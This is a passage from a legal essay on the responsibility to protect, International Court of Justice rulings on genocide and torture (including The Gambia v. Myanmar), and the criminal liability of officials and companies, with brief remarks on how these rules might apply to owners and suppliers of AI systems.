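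The commission reserved force for exceptional cases. Its "just cause" threshold required large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, "actual or apprehended", so outsiders did not have to wait for the killing to begin. Genocidal intent was not necessary, and the harm could result from a state's deliberate action, neglect or collapse. The commission declined to say how many deaths counted as large-scale. It excluded systematic racial discrimination and the overthrow of an elected government as grounds for force, unless they led to killing or expulsion on that scale.

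Four precautionary principles then applied:

- **Right intention:** the main purpose must be to halt or avert suffering, whatever other motives the interveners have.
- **Last resort:** there must be reasonable grounds to believe that peaceful measures would not have worked.
- **Proportional means:** the scale, duration and intensity must be the minimum needed to protect people.
- **Reasonable prospects:** the operation must have a fair chance of success and must be unlikely to make matters worse.

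The commission admitted that the last principle would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council, and perhaps against other major powers. It accepted this double standard, reasoning that being unable to help in every case was no reason to withhold help where it was possible.

The commission said that interveners must always ask the Security Council for authorisation first. If the Council refused or took too long, they could go to the General Assembly in emergency session, or a regional organisation could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commission did not endorse action by individual states outside these routes, but it warned the Council that if it failed in "conscience-shocking situations", concerned states might not rule out other means.

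### What governments kept and dropped in 2005

World leaders took up the idea at a UN summit in September 2005 and adopted the World Summit Outcome without a vote. Paragraphs 138 and 139 set out R2P. They differ from the commission's report on almost every point about the use of force.

| Question | 2001 commission | 2005 World Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including from state collapse or a natural disaster that the state will not or cannot handle | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
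| When has a state failed? | When it is "unwilling or unable" to halt or avert the harm | When its authorities "are manifestly failing" to protect people |
| What do outsiders owe? | A responsibility to react, with force in extreme cases | A responsibility to use peaceful means; for anything stronger, leaders are "prepared" to act "on a case-by-case basis" |
| What tests must force pass? | Just cause and the four precautionary principles | Peaceful means must be inadequate and the state manifestly failing |
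| Who can authorise it? | The Council first, then the Assembly or a regional organisation | The Council, cooperating with regional organisations "as appropriate" |
| What about the veto? | Permanent members should not use it against a majority when their vital interests are not involved | No provision |
| What happens afterwards? | A responsibility to rebuild | No provision in these paragraphs |

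Governments removed Annan's request that the Council adopt criteria for the use of force. The United States did not want criteria that might limit its freedom to act, while Russia, China and many developing countries feared that others would use them to justify bypassing the Council. An early draft also asked the permanent members not to veto action against atrocities, but negotiators dropped that request.

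The difference between "responsibility" and "prepared" was also deliberate. In August 2005 the American ambassador, John Bolton, wrote to other delegations that his government would not accept a legal obligation to intervene. He also wanted the text not to rule out action without the Council's authorisation.

The narrower list has had practical effects. When Myanmar's military government obstructed foreign aid after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister suggested invoking R2P. The UN's adviser on R2P replied that the 2005 text did not cover natural disasters.

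The summit did secure the assent of governments, which the commission, made up of twelve individuals chosen by Canada, could not provide. In 2005 every member state accepted that it must protect its own people from four named wrongs and that other states could legitimately take an interest if it did not. Governments were evidently much more willing to agree on what was forbidden than on when others could use force against them.

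Leaving out the criteria hurt even states that distrust intervention, because the four principles would have given them standards for criticising a bad operation. Brazil tried to restore some of the principles in November 2011, after the Libya campaign. Its proposal, called "responsibility while protecting", was that force should be a last resort, do as little harm as possible and remain under the Council's supervision throughout. Governments discussed the proposal but never adopted it.

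### The three pillars and the legal status of R2P

In January 2009 Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, reorganised the 2005 text into three "pillars". The first is each state's responsibility to protect its own population. The second is the commitment of other states to help it do so, for example by training police or mediating in a dispute. The third is a timely and decisive collective response when a state manifestly fails to protect its population. This response includes diplomacy, investigations and sanctions as well as force. Ban insisted that the pillars were equally important and that states need not work through them in order, so the Council could respond to a massacre without first trying years of assistance.

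R2P is a political commitment and gives no state a new legal right to use force. The 2005 text is a General Assembly resolution, which does not by itself bind states, and in it states declare that they are prepared to take collective action. They would do so through the Security Council under Chapter VII, which already allowed the Council to authorise force, as it did in 1992 to protect aid deliveries in Somalia. Ban said in 2009 that R2P left the Charter's limits on force in place and even reinforced them.

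Some of the duties underlying R2P are legally binding anyway. A government that commits genocide breaches a treaty and a peremptory norm, whether or not it accepts R2P. But a government that stops supporting the third pillar breaks a promise without breaking the law.

Britain has argued that the Council's failure to live up to R2P justifies acting without it. The European Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Illegal but legitimate*, a commentary on the British doctrine, answers that R2P explicitly requires the Council's authorisation for any coercive response. This is a slight overstatement, because paragraph 139 commits leaders to act through the Council but doesn't expressly forbid other routes. The prohibition comes from the Charter. Still, in 2005 governments removed the alternatives to the Council that the commission had offered, which is strong evidence against a customary right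 to intervene alone.

### Where states stood in 2026

The General Assembly has debated R2P or held an informal dialogue on it almost every year since 2009. In May 2021 it voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to make R2P a regular agenda item and to request annual reports. China and Russia voted against, as did Indonesia, which said it supported R2P but saw no need for a separate agenda item. The vote is therefore only a rough measure of support for R2P.

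*Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (United Nations, 2026), the Secretary-General's eighteenth report, is almost entirely about prevention. It counts more than 120 armed conflicts in 2025 and recommends that each government appoint an official to coordinate the prevention of atrocities. It devotes one paragraph to collective action through the Council, largely repeating the 2005 wording.

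The report also estimates that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest, or beyond the reach of state services. R2P works poorly for them because it gives first responsibility for protecting them to a government that may not control the area. People living on the holdings of a private owner whom no state could control would be in a similar position.

The Assembly discussed the report on 6 July 2026. Fifty states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries in all, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). The Centre campaigns for R2P and is the secretariat for a group of more than fifty governments that support it. By its count, the overwhelming majority of speakers reaffirmed the 2005 commitment. But more than half of the UN's 193 members, including China,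 neither spoke nor joined a group statement.

The most striking opposition came from the United States, which had helped negotiate the 2005 text. The United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of the afternoon session records the US delegate calling R2P "a dangerous concept" that erodes sovereignty and invites selective action under a humanitarian guise. The delegate stressed that the 2005 text is not legally binding and that each state is responsible for its own population. In the same session, Russia said that the Libya intervention had left R2P without a political future and objected that "atrocity crimes" is not a term of international law. The objection is correct, since ethnic cleansing is not a separate crime, though acts of ethnic cleansing usually amount to genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

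The Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations' *Delegation's Statement at General Assembly* (2026) went further and denied that states ever reached common ground on R2P. This is hard to reconcile with the unopposed adoption of the 2005 text, although states have disagreed about its meaning ever since. Brazil was more measured. It agreed that R2P is neither a binding instrument nor customary law, but said it remained committed to improving R2P and again asked for agreed principles and procedures to govern collective action.

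Cuba asked who decides when R2P applies, and by what criteria. The UN *General Assembly* transcript of the morning session shows that some supporters had similar worries. Nigeria, which supported R2P, argued that a crisis must spread across borders before anyone can invoke it. The 2005 text contains no such requirement, so even governments that endorse R2P differ on when it applies.

Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised Gaza and the occupied Palestinian territory, many as evidence of double standards. Pakistan said that countries once eager for unilateral intervention were now unwilling to carry out the collective responsibility agreed in 2005. The case-by-case wording helps explain why this complaint recurs, because it lets the Council act in one crisis and ignore another without having to explain the difference.

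Myanmar's delegate, who represents the civilian government that the army overthrew in 2021, wanted more intervention. He addressed each of the three pillars, said that the army had killed more than 8,100 people, and asked the Council for a Chapter VII resolution and a halt to supplies of arms and jet fuel. The people he spoke for would see outside help as defending their right to choose their own government, while the generals would call it an attack on Myanmar's sovereignty.

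### Pledges to restrain the veto

After 2005, the French-Mexican proposal and the code of conduct revived the commission's request that permanent members hold back their vetoes. The French-Mexican proposal grew out of a plan that French foreign minister Laurent Fabius put forward in 2013. At the request of at least fifty states, the Secretary-General would determine whether mass atrocities were taking place, but the pledge to hold back vetoes would not apply when a permanent member's "vital national interests" were at stake. Mexico told the Assembly in July 2026 that 118 states supported the proposal, eleven more than Security Council Report had counted earlier in the year.

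The code of conduct came from a group of smaller states known as ACT (Accountability, Coherence and Transparency), and it covers elected members of the Council as well as permanent ones. It protects only "credible" drafts, and each signatory judges for itself which drafts are credible. A signatory may also abstain, and seven abstentions are enough to deny a draft the nine votes it needs.

Neither pledge has yet restrained the United States, Russia or China, which use the veto most and have joined neither. Britain and France had stopped casting vetoes long before either pledge existed. In his 2026 report, the Secretary-General noted only that the permanent members "have been encouraged to exercise restraint".

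## Court judgments against states

One government can sue another at the International Court of Justice even when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. Since 1970 the court has gradually let more states bring cases over breaches of peremptory norms. In November 2026 The Gambia, a small West African country, won a ruling that Myanmar, some 11,000 kilometres away, had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The court has been much less successful at protecting people while a case is under way or getting them compensated afterwards.

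### Duties owed to all, and the need for consent

The ICJ first described obligations owed to all states in a 1970 judgment about an electricity company. Barcelona Traction, registered in Canada, supplied power in Catalonia until a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, most of whom were Belgian. The judges dismissed the case because any injury was to the company, so only Canada could bring a claim. Their remarks on obligations owed to all states did not affect the result.

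Many lawyers read that remark as the court making amends for its 1966 ruling that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest in how South Africa treated the people of Namibia. The court still needed the accused state's consent to hear a case.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo ran into that limit when it sued Rwanda in 2002, alleging that Rwandan troops had committed massacres, rape and genocide in eastern Congo. Article IX of the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, lets parties take disputes to the ICJ. But Rwanda had joined the treaty in 1975 with a reservation that excluded Article IX. Congo argued that no reservation could override a peremptory norm. In February 2006 the judges agreed that the ban on genocide was peremptory, but they declined by fifteen votes to two to hear the case. They reasoned that Rwanda's reservation only withheld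 consent to one way of settling disputes about genocide and did not permit genocide itself. Five judges in the majority wrote separately that the court should reconsider whether states may make such reservations.

Congo's parallel suit against Uganda, over the same war, went ahead because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in general declarations. In 2005 the court held that Uganda had used force unlawfully and that its soldiers had killed and tortured civilians. In 2022 it awarded Congo $325 million of the more than $11 billion Congo had claimed, and Uganda began paying that September. Congolese victims of the two armies thus got very different results because of the court's jurisdiction, not the soldiers' conduct.

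The United States and China have also made reservations to Article IX. In 1999 Yugoslavia accused the United States of genocide over the Kosovo bombing, and the ICJ removed the case from its list because the United States had not consented to its jurisdiction.

### Serbia and the duty to prevent genocide

Bosnia sued Yugoslavia, the state that later became Serbia, in March 1993, during the Bosnian war. Within three weeks the ICJ ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, and repeated the order that September. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 mostly Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The court did not give its final ruling until February 2007.

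The International Court of Justice held that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide but that Serbia had not committed it. Serbia had armed the Bosnian Serb army and paid many of its officers, but Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the killings or had effective control over the operation. The evidence was incomplete because Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's records and the judges declined to order it to produce full copies. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticised this refusal in his dissent.

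Serbia lost on the separate duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention, which the judges read as a duty of due diligence. A state must use "all means reasonably available" to it, but it need not succeed. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, which in turn depends on its distance from the events and the strength of its links with those people. It must also stay within international law. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state, and it did nothing to prevent the genocide.

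The judges also held that a state cannot defend itself by showing that its efforts alone would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have worked. This rule is demanding for anyone with great influence. For example, a company that supplied the AI systems behind an atrocity could do far more to stop it than a distant observer. But the convention's duty binds states, so it would fall on the company's government.

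The judges awarded Bosnia no compensation because they were not sure enough that the genocide would have been prevented if Serbia had done its duty. A state can therefore breach the duty to prevent genocide without proof that its help would have worked, but it does not have to pay compensation without that proof, so the practical penalty for standing by is quite low.

The ICJ also ordered Serbia to hand over genocide suspects to the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Serbia arrested the most wanted of them, the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić, in May 2011, more than four years later. By then the European Union had made cooperation with the tribunal a condition of progress towards membership, which probably mattered more than the judgment.

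### Immunity in other countries' courts

Victims cannot sue at the ICJ themselves, but they may try to sue a foreign government in a national court. State immunity, the rule of customary law that one state's courts do not judge another state's official acts, usually prevents this.

German forces deported Luigi Ferrini from Italy in 1944 and made him work in the German arms industry. Sixty years later, Italy's highest court of appeal let him sue Germany, reasoning that a state could not claim immunity for a crime that breached a peremptory norm. Other Italian courts followed this ruling and also let Greek relatives of villagers massacred at Distomo in 1944 pursue a claim against a German-owned villa on Lake Como. Germany admitted the crimes but sued Italy at the ICJ for violating its immunity.

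In February 2012 Germany won by twelve votes to three. The majority reasoned that the ban on forced labour governs what a state may do, while immunity governs which courts may judge it. The rules therefore do not conflict, and the peremptory norm has nothing to override. The judges expressed surprise and regret that Germany had refused to compensate some groups of victims, but held that it kept its immunity even if those victims had no other remedy. They did not decide whether individual officials can claim immunity from prosecution.

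The ruling has a practical justification. Without immunity, courts in any country could reopen claims from old wars and seize foreign property to pay them, and governments would have less reason to conclude peace settlements. But the ruling also lets states breach a peremptory norm and then use immunity, an ordinary rule, to keep their victims out of court. Italy's Constitutional Court rejected that result in 2014, holding that the Italian constitution guaranteed victims access to a judge and that Italian courts therefore could not apply the ICJ's ruling. Germany sued again in 2022, and Italy then set up a fund to pay the victims itself.

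### Hissène Habré and the right of any party to sue

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and a Chadian commission of inquiry later estimated that his government killed 40,000 people. He fled to Senegal. The UN Convention against Torture requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory either to submit the case for prosecution or to extradite the suspect. Senegal did neither for many years. In 2009 Belgium, which had asked for Habré's extradition, took Senegal to the ICJ.

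Senegal objected that none of the victims had been Belgian when the crimes took place. In July 2012 the judges held that this did not matter, because all parties to the convention have a common interest in preventing torture and denying torturers a refuge. Each party therefore owes its duties to all the others, and any of them may sue. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes partes*, meaning that they are owed to all parties to a treaty rather than to all states. Unlike the remark in *Barcelona Traction*, this holding decided the case. Canada and the Netherlands relied on it in 2023 when they sued Syria over torture.

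The judges ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. A month later Senegal agreed with the African Union to create a special court in Dakar. In May 2016 that court convicted Habré of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture, and sentenced him to life in prison. Its appeal chamber upheld the sentence in 2017 and awarded the victims about 82 billion CFA francs, roughly €125 million. The victims had received none of the money when Habré died in August 2021.

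Belgium v. Senegal had the clearest result of all the ICJ's rulings on peremptory norms, but other factors contributed to that result. Chadian survivors had campaigned for a trial for more than a decade, and Senegal had elected a new president, Macky Sall, a few months before the judgment. Trying a former foreign ruler also carried little political risk for the Senegalese government, compared with the risk a government would take by prosecuting its own generals.

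### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked security posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in the north of Rakhine state. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Bangladesh could not sue Myanmar because it had made a reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, so The Gambia sued in November 2019. The Gambia's justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had been a prosecutor at the UN tribunal for Rwanda and had heard the refugees' accounts in the camps.

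Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's civilian leader, went to The Hague to defend the army, but in January 2020 the ICJ's seventeen judges ruled unanimously against her government. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*, they found that the Rohingya still faced a threat and ordered Myanmar to "take all measures within its power" to prevent genocidal acts and to report back within four months. Myanmar also had to preserve evidence.

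That April the government instructed officials and soldiers not to commit genocidal acts or destroy evidence. But it left in place the laws that denied most Rohingya citizenship and freedom of movement. The army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi in February 2021 and took over the defence of the case. Around 150,000 more Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2024 and early 2025, many of them to escape fighting between the army and the Arakan Army, a rebel force that no order to Myanmar's government could restrain.

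Myanmar first tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that The Gambia was acting for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states that supported the suit, and that only a state specially affected by the events could sue. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2022), decided on 22 July, the International Court of Justice rejected all the objections. The court extended its reasoning in the Habré case to genocide, so any party to the convention may sue another if both have accepted Article IX. Only Judge Xue Hanqin dissented on this point, because she thought that a common interest in a treaty did not by itself entitle every party to sue over it.

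There is a real risk that governments will use this right to harass their rivals. But when a state attacks its own minority, there may be no injured state to bring a case. If the judges had agreed with Myanmar, no state could have sued it over the Rohingya, because the one neighbour with a plausible injury of its own had opted out of the court's jurisdiction.

### How the judges inferred intent

Both sides argued the case at hearings in January 2026, and the judges heard Rohingya survivors in closed sessions. On 19 November they ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time the ICJ had found a state responsible for the crime. *Top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide against Muslim Rohingya* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026) reports that it was the fourth time since the Holocaust that any international court had found genocide proved.

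Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Few governments put such an intent in writing, so judges usually have to infer it from what soldiers and officials did. The International Court of Justice will do so only if the evidence allows no other reasonable conclusion. Croatia failed this test in 2015, when the court rejected both its genocide claim against Serbia and Serbia's counterclaim.

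The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026) covers events in ten villages, three of them in detail, before turning to the campaign as a whole. The judges considered four groups of facts:

- **Context:** discriminatory laws, hate speech by army leaders and on a network of military Facebook accounts, earlier operations against the Rohingya, and their mass displacement.
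- **Selection:** soldiers singled out Rohingya villages and burned or razed them, and the authorities settled other communities on the land.
- **Attacks on the foundations of the group:** sexual violence and the targeting of children.
- **System and scale:** the campaign was organised, and it was large. The judges found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya, as ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) records.

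Myanmar maintained that it had been fighting insurgents, but the judges rejected this as an explanation for the campaign. They also settled a point that had confused many lawyers: genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it need not be the only intent, as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explains in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. An army may want to defeat rebels and clear land for other settlers, and also want to destroy the people who live there.

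The judges found three of the acts listed in the convention: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. They did not find that Myanmar had imposed conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically. Khaled Elmahmoud, in *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), notes that the court reached a similar conclusion in the Croatian case. The judges again held that driving people from their homes is not in itself genocide, though losing relatives, fleeing under attack and being unable to return for years can cause mental harm serious enough to fall under the convention.

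In the Balkan cases, the ICJ could rely on criminal trials at the Yugoslav tribunal, where defence lawyers had already cross-examined witnesses. No such trials had taken place over Myanmar, so the judges relied on two bodies the UN had set up to investigate. One, a fact-finding mission, had asked only whether there were "reasonable grounds" to believe something had happened. Milanovic reports that the judges treated its findings with some caution but thought its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to the other, the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, which had collected evidence to the standard of a criminal trial.

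### The six dissenters

Vice-President Julia Sebutinde and Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress wrote a joint dissent. Each party was entitled to appoint a judge for the case. Myanmar appointed Kress, and The Gambia appointed Navi Pillay, who was in the majority. The permanent judges divided eight to five.

The dissenters agreed with the majority about most of the law. As Milanovic summarises in EJIL:Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they objected that the majority repeated the strict tests from the Balkan cases and then applied them loosely. In their view, even if all the evidence from the UN investigators was true, genocidal intent was not the only reasonable inference. The evidence could also fit ethnic cleansing, in which the aim is to drive people out and the killing is meant to frighten them into leaving.

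This objection is serious, because most of the Rohingya in the area got out alive. But the judges found that Myanmar's forces attacked people as they fled, which an army that only wanted them gone would have no obvious reason to do. Killing small children is also hard to explain as a way to make people leave. These facts make an intent to destroy at least part of the group very plausible. Whether the facts rule out every other reasonable explanation is a much closer question, and it is not surprising that experienced judges disagreed.

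Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, side with the critics. They argue that the ICJ's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that blurring these categories will not necessarily strengthen the Genocide Convention. Milanovic agrees that the majority handled the evidence more flexibly than the court had before, but considers the result legitimate on the whole.

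The argument over the word "genocide" matters so much partly because no general treaty on crimes against humanity lets one state sue another at the ICJ, even though the ban on those crimes is also peremptory. States plan to negotiate such a treaty in 2028 and 2029. For now, a government that wants to sue over a massacre has a strong reason to call it genocide, and judges who find mass murder but not genocide may have to dismiss the claim.

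### What Myanmar has to do

The judges ordered Myanmar to prosecute the perpetrators, to allow the Rohingya to return safely and voluntarily, and to restore their property. Velez (2026) adds in *Myanmar* that the order covers reuniting families. Myanmar must compensate people for what it cannot restore, in an amount the ICJ will set in later proceedings. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done.

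*Reparation for the Rohingya* (Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig, EJIL:Talk!, 2026) describes the judgment against Myanmar as the first time the ICJ has ordered reparation at the request of a state not itself injured. The judges also ordered Myanmar to guarantee that it would not repeat the crime. They normally presume that a state which has lost a case will behave in future, but they did not presume this of Myanmar, citing its continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and its persistent denial that any harm had occurred.

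But the judges refused The Gambia's request that Myanmar grant all Rohingya citizenship, which they considered beyond what was appropriate. Two judges in the majority, Pillay and Leonardo Brant, criticised the refusal. It is a significant limit because decades of statelessness made the Rohingya easy to persecute, and people who return without citizenship will again depend on the goodwill of the state that expelled them.

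The government also does not fully control whether the Rohingya can return. The Arakan Army captured the last base held by Myanmar's army on the border with Bangladesh in December 2024. The ICJ has no power over armed groups, so it cannot order the Arakan Army to let anyone back. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees are still in Bangladesh, most of them in crowded camps.

The day after the ruling, Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called it unfair, AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). At the hearings in January, Myanmar's representative, Ko Ko Hlaing, had warned that a finding of genocide would leave an "indelible stain" on the country, according to The Muslim News. Even a military government under heavy sanctions evidently cared enough about the label to spend years contesting it in court, but that concern did not lead it to let the Rohingya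 come home during the case.

### A duty that begins with a serious risk

The ruling may matter most to governments that have never harmed the Rohingya. In 2007 the ICJ had held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but that the state breaches the duty only if genocide then takes place. A government could therefore ignore every warning and escape responsibility if the perpetrators failed or gave up.

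The ICJ has now dropped that condition. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reports that the court recognised that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. Milanovic considers this the judgment's one clear departure from earlier rulings. The change made little difference to Myanmar's responsibility for 2017, since the genocide had happened, but it could matter a great deal to a state that sells weapons to a government showing warning signs of genocide. Another state could now argue that the seller is already in breach, before a court establishes that genocide has occurred.

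The change makes the duty more useful, because a duty to prevent a crime should apply while there is still time to prevent it. It also makes the duty less certain, because judges will have to decide how serious a risk must be before the duty applies, and will be judging governments for failing to act on a crime that may never happen.

### Delay, obedience and enforcement

The ICJ has usually ruled long after the crimes.

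| Case | Crimes committed | Suit filed | Ruling on the merits | Years from the last crimes to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo v. Uganda | 1998–2003 | 1999 | 2005 | 2 |
| Bosnia v. Serbia | 1992–1995 | 1993 | 2007 | 12 |
| Croatia v. Serbia | 1991–1995 | 1999 | 2015 | 20 |
| Belgium v. Senegal | 1982–1990 | 2009 | 2012 | 22 |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 2016–2017 | 2019 | 2026 | 9 |

Governments caused some of this delay by waiting years to sue. But The Gambia filed about two years after the main killings and then waited seven more years for a judgment.

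Interim orders are supposed to protect people until the court rules, and the ICJ confirmed in 2001 that they are binding. In the gravest cases, states have mostly disobeyed them. The court later held that Serbia had violated its orders of 1993 and that Uganda had violated an order of 2000. Russia ignored an order in March 2022 to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. Senegal, by contrast, was under no order. It promised the court in 2009 that it would not let Habré leave before the ruling, and it kept that promise.

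South Africa's case against Israel over the war in Gaza is still pending, and probably years from a decision. South Africa filed it in December 2023, relying on the right of any party to sue. The ICJ has issued several interim orders, including one in May 2024 to halt any offensive in Rafah that could bring about the physical destruction of Palestinians there. Israel, which denies genocide, read the order as leaving room for its operation and continued it. The judgment on Myanmar will influence the case, but Milanovic notes that most of the Rohingya victims were already in the soldiers' power when they died, whereas most deaths in Gaza resulted from the fighting itself. He argues that it is harder to separate an intent to destroy a group from an intent to win a war when people die in the fighting.

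States often obey final judgments in other kinds of dispute. Libya withdrew from the Aouzou Strip within four months of the ICJ's February 1994 judgment awarding it to Chad. But Libya and Chad had agreed to let the court settle their border, and neither government had to admit to a crime or put its own commanders on trial.

If Myanmar does not comply with the court's orders, The Gambia can turn only to the Security Council, which has never used its power to enforce an ICJ judgment. Nicaragua asked the Council to enforce one in 1986, after winning its case over American support for the contras, and the United States vetoed the resolution. China and Russia vetoed a resolution on Myanmar in 2007, though they let a milder one pass in 2022. Compliance therefore depends mainly on pressure from other governments, which may use the ruling to justify imposing sanctions on Myanmar or refusing to sell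 it arms.

### Which atrocities reach the judges

The ICJ's record is a poor guide to how often states breach peremptory norms. A case requires an accused state that has consented to the court's jurisdiction, another government willing to pay for years of litigation, and surviving evidence. If any of these is missing, an atrocity leads to no judgment. When a claim fails, as Croatia's did, it may mean only that the evidence did not meet a very strict test. Judgments also cannot show how many massacres the fear of being sued has prevented.

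A judgment is much better evidence of what happened in the case it decides. Both governments can challenge the witnesses and documents, and the judges must give reasons for believing one side. Future Myanmar governments may deny the killings at Tula Toli, one of the three villages that the ICJ examined in detail, but they will have to dispute findings that Myanmar's own lawyers had every opportunity to contest.

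Myanmar had refused to let the UN's investigators in, so the case depended heavily on the accounts of survivors who reached Bangladesh. If an owner's AI systems guarded a territory and let nobody leave, there might be no such witnesses. Neighbouring states could then have the right to sue but no evidence, unless they had secured a right of inspection beforehand.

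## Prosecutions and lawsuits against individuals and companies

The ICJ could rule that Myanmar had committed genocide, but only a criminal court could imprison the country's generals. The record of criminal courts matters here because many AI-empowered principals would be people or companies. The bans on genocide, torture and slavery clearly bind people, but lawyers still dispute whether they bind companies. In either case, a court can do little until a government makes an arrest or lets a lawsuit proceed.

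### Nuremberg and the industrialists

The Allied tribunal at Nuremberg tried 22 leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946. Defence lawyers argued that international law applied only to states, and that a person who carried out a state's policy could not be held responsible for it. The judges replied that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and convicted 19 of the defendants. Neither high office nor a superior's orders counted as a defence, though orders could reduce a sentence. The defendants could fairly complain that the Allies had written some of this law after the fact, particularly the crime of waging aggressive war. Later defendants had much less reason to complain, because the UN General Assembly endorsed the tribunal's principles in December 1946.

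American military tribunals then tried 41 men from the steel group Flick, the chemical company IG Farben and the arms maker Krupp. They convicted 27, mostly for using forced labour or plundering occupied countries. Alfried Krupp received twelve years and lost his property, but in 1951 the American High Commissioner in Germany freed him and gave the property back.

The most instructive cases on supplier liability concern Zyklon B, a pesticide that the SS used in its gas chambers. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced the distributor Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying the gas knowing that the SS used it to kill people. IG Farben held a large stake in another firm that sold Zyklon B, but American judges acquitted its directors on this charge because prosecutors had not shown that the directors knew the gas was being used to kill people.

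AI developers also sell a product with many lawful uses, so under this test a developer's guilt would depend on what it knew about a particular customer. A company that monitors how customers use its models would find it hard to plead ignorance, which unfortunately gives it a reason not to monitor them.

None of the companies was itself a defendant. The Allies seized IG Farben and broke it up by administrative order, not as a criminal sentence.

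### Furundžija and the ban on torture

In May 1993 Anto Furundžija, who commanded a unit of Bosnian Croat military police, interrogated a woman while another soldier raped her. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in December 1998 and sentenced him to ten years. The judges held that his questioning was an integral part of the torture, even though he had not touched her.

The judges also explained what peremptory status means for an individual torturer. A national law or amnesty that permits torture has no legal effect abroad, and a later government at home may disregard it too. People must obey the ban even if their own legislature or ruler orders them to break it. Under universal jurisdiction, any state may investigate and punish a torturer, or extradite him, wherever the crime took place. The judges did not need these points to convict Furundžija, since the Security Council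 had given the tribunal its powers, but other courts have relied on them.

The judgment also set out an influential test for accomplices. A person aids a crime by giving "practical assistance, encouragement, or moral support" that has a substantial effect on the crime, while knowing that this helps the perpetrator. The accomplice need not want the crime to happen. Lawyers for torture victims have since tried to apply this test to companies.

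### Pinochet and the immunity of officials

Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, and his security services tortured tens of thousands of people. In October 1998 British police arrested him in a London clinic at the request of a Spanish judge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that he had no immunity. It had to set that ruling aside because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, had links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case.

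A new panel reached the same result by six to one in March 1999, but on narrower grounds. The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as something a public official does or allows. Most of the judges held that states had given up former officials' immunity for torture by joining the convention, because otherwise nobody could prosecute those officials abroad and the convention would make no sense. But Britain, Chile and Spain had not all joined until late 1988, so most of the charges could not proceed. The British government sent Pinochet home in March 2000 because of his health. Chilean judges later charged him, but he died in 2006 without being convicted.

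The convention's definition of torture does not cover someone who tortures a captive on private land with no official involved, though this is still an ordinary crime. Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, torture can be a crime against humanity without an official's involvement, but only as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organisation. The statute would therefore not cover an owner who tortured a few people for pleasure.

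The Lords agreed that a serving head of state would have been immune. In 2002 the ICJ held, by thirteen votes to three, that serving foreign ministers are also immune in other countries' criminal courts, even for crimes against humanity. The case arose after Belgium issued a warrant for the Congolese foreign minister Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, whom it accused of inciting massacres. The judges added that a minister's own state may still prosecute or waive the immunity, other states may prosecute some acts after the minister leaves office, and some international courts may act at any time.

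Serving leaders have to travel and negotiate, and without immunity a hostile prosecutor could stop them. But immunity also gives dictators a reason to stay in office. In July 2025 France's highest court annulled an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he had still been president of Syria when French judges issued it. The court noted that the judges could issue a new one now that he had lost power, and they soon did.

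Lower-ranking officials have immunity only for official acts. In 2017 the International Law Commission voted 21 to 8 that this immunity should not apply to genocide, torture and other grave crimes. Governments still disagree about whether this exception is already law.

### The ICC's record

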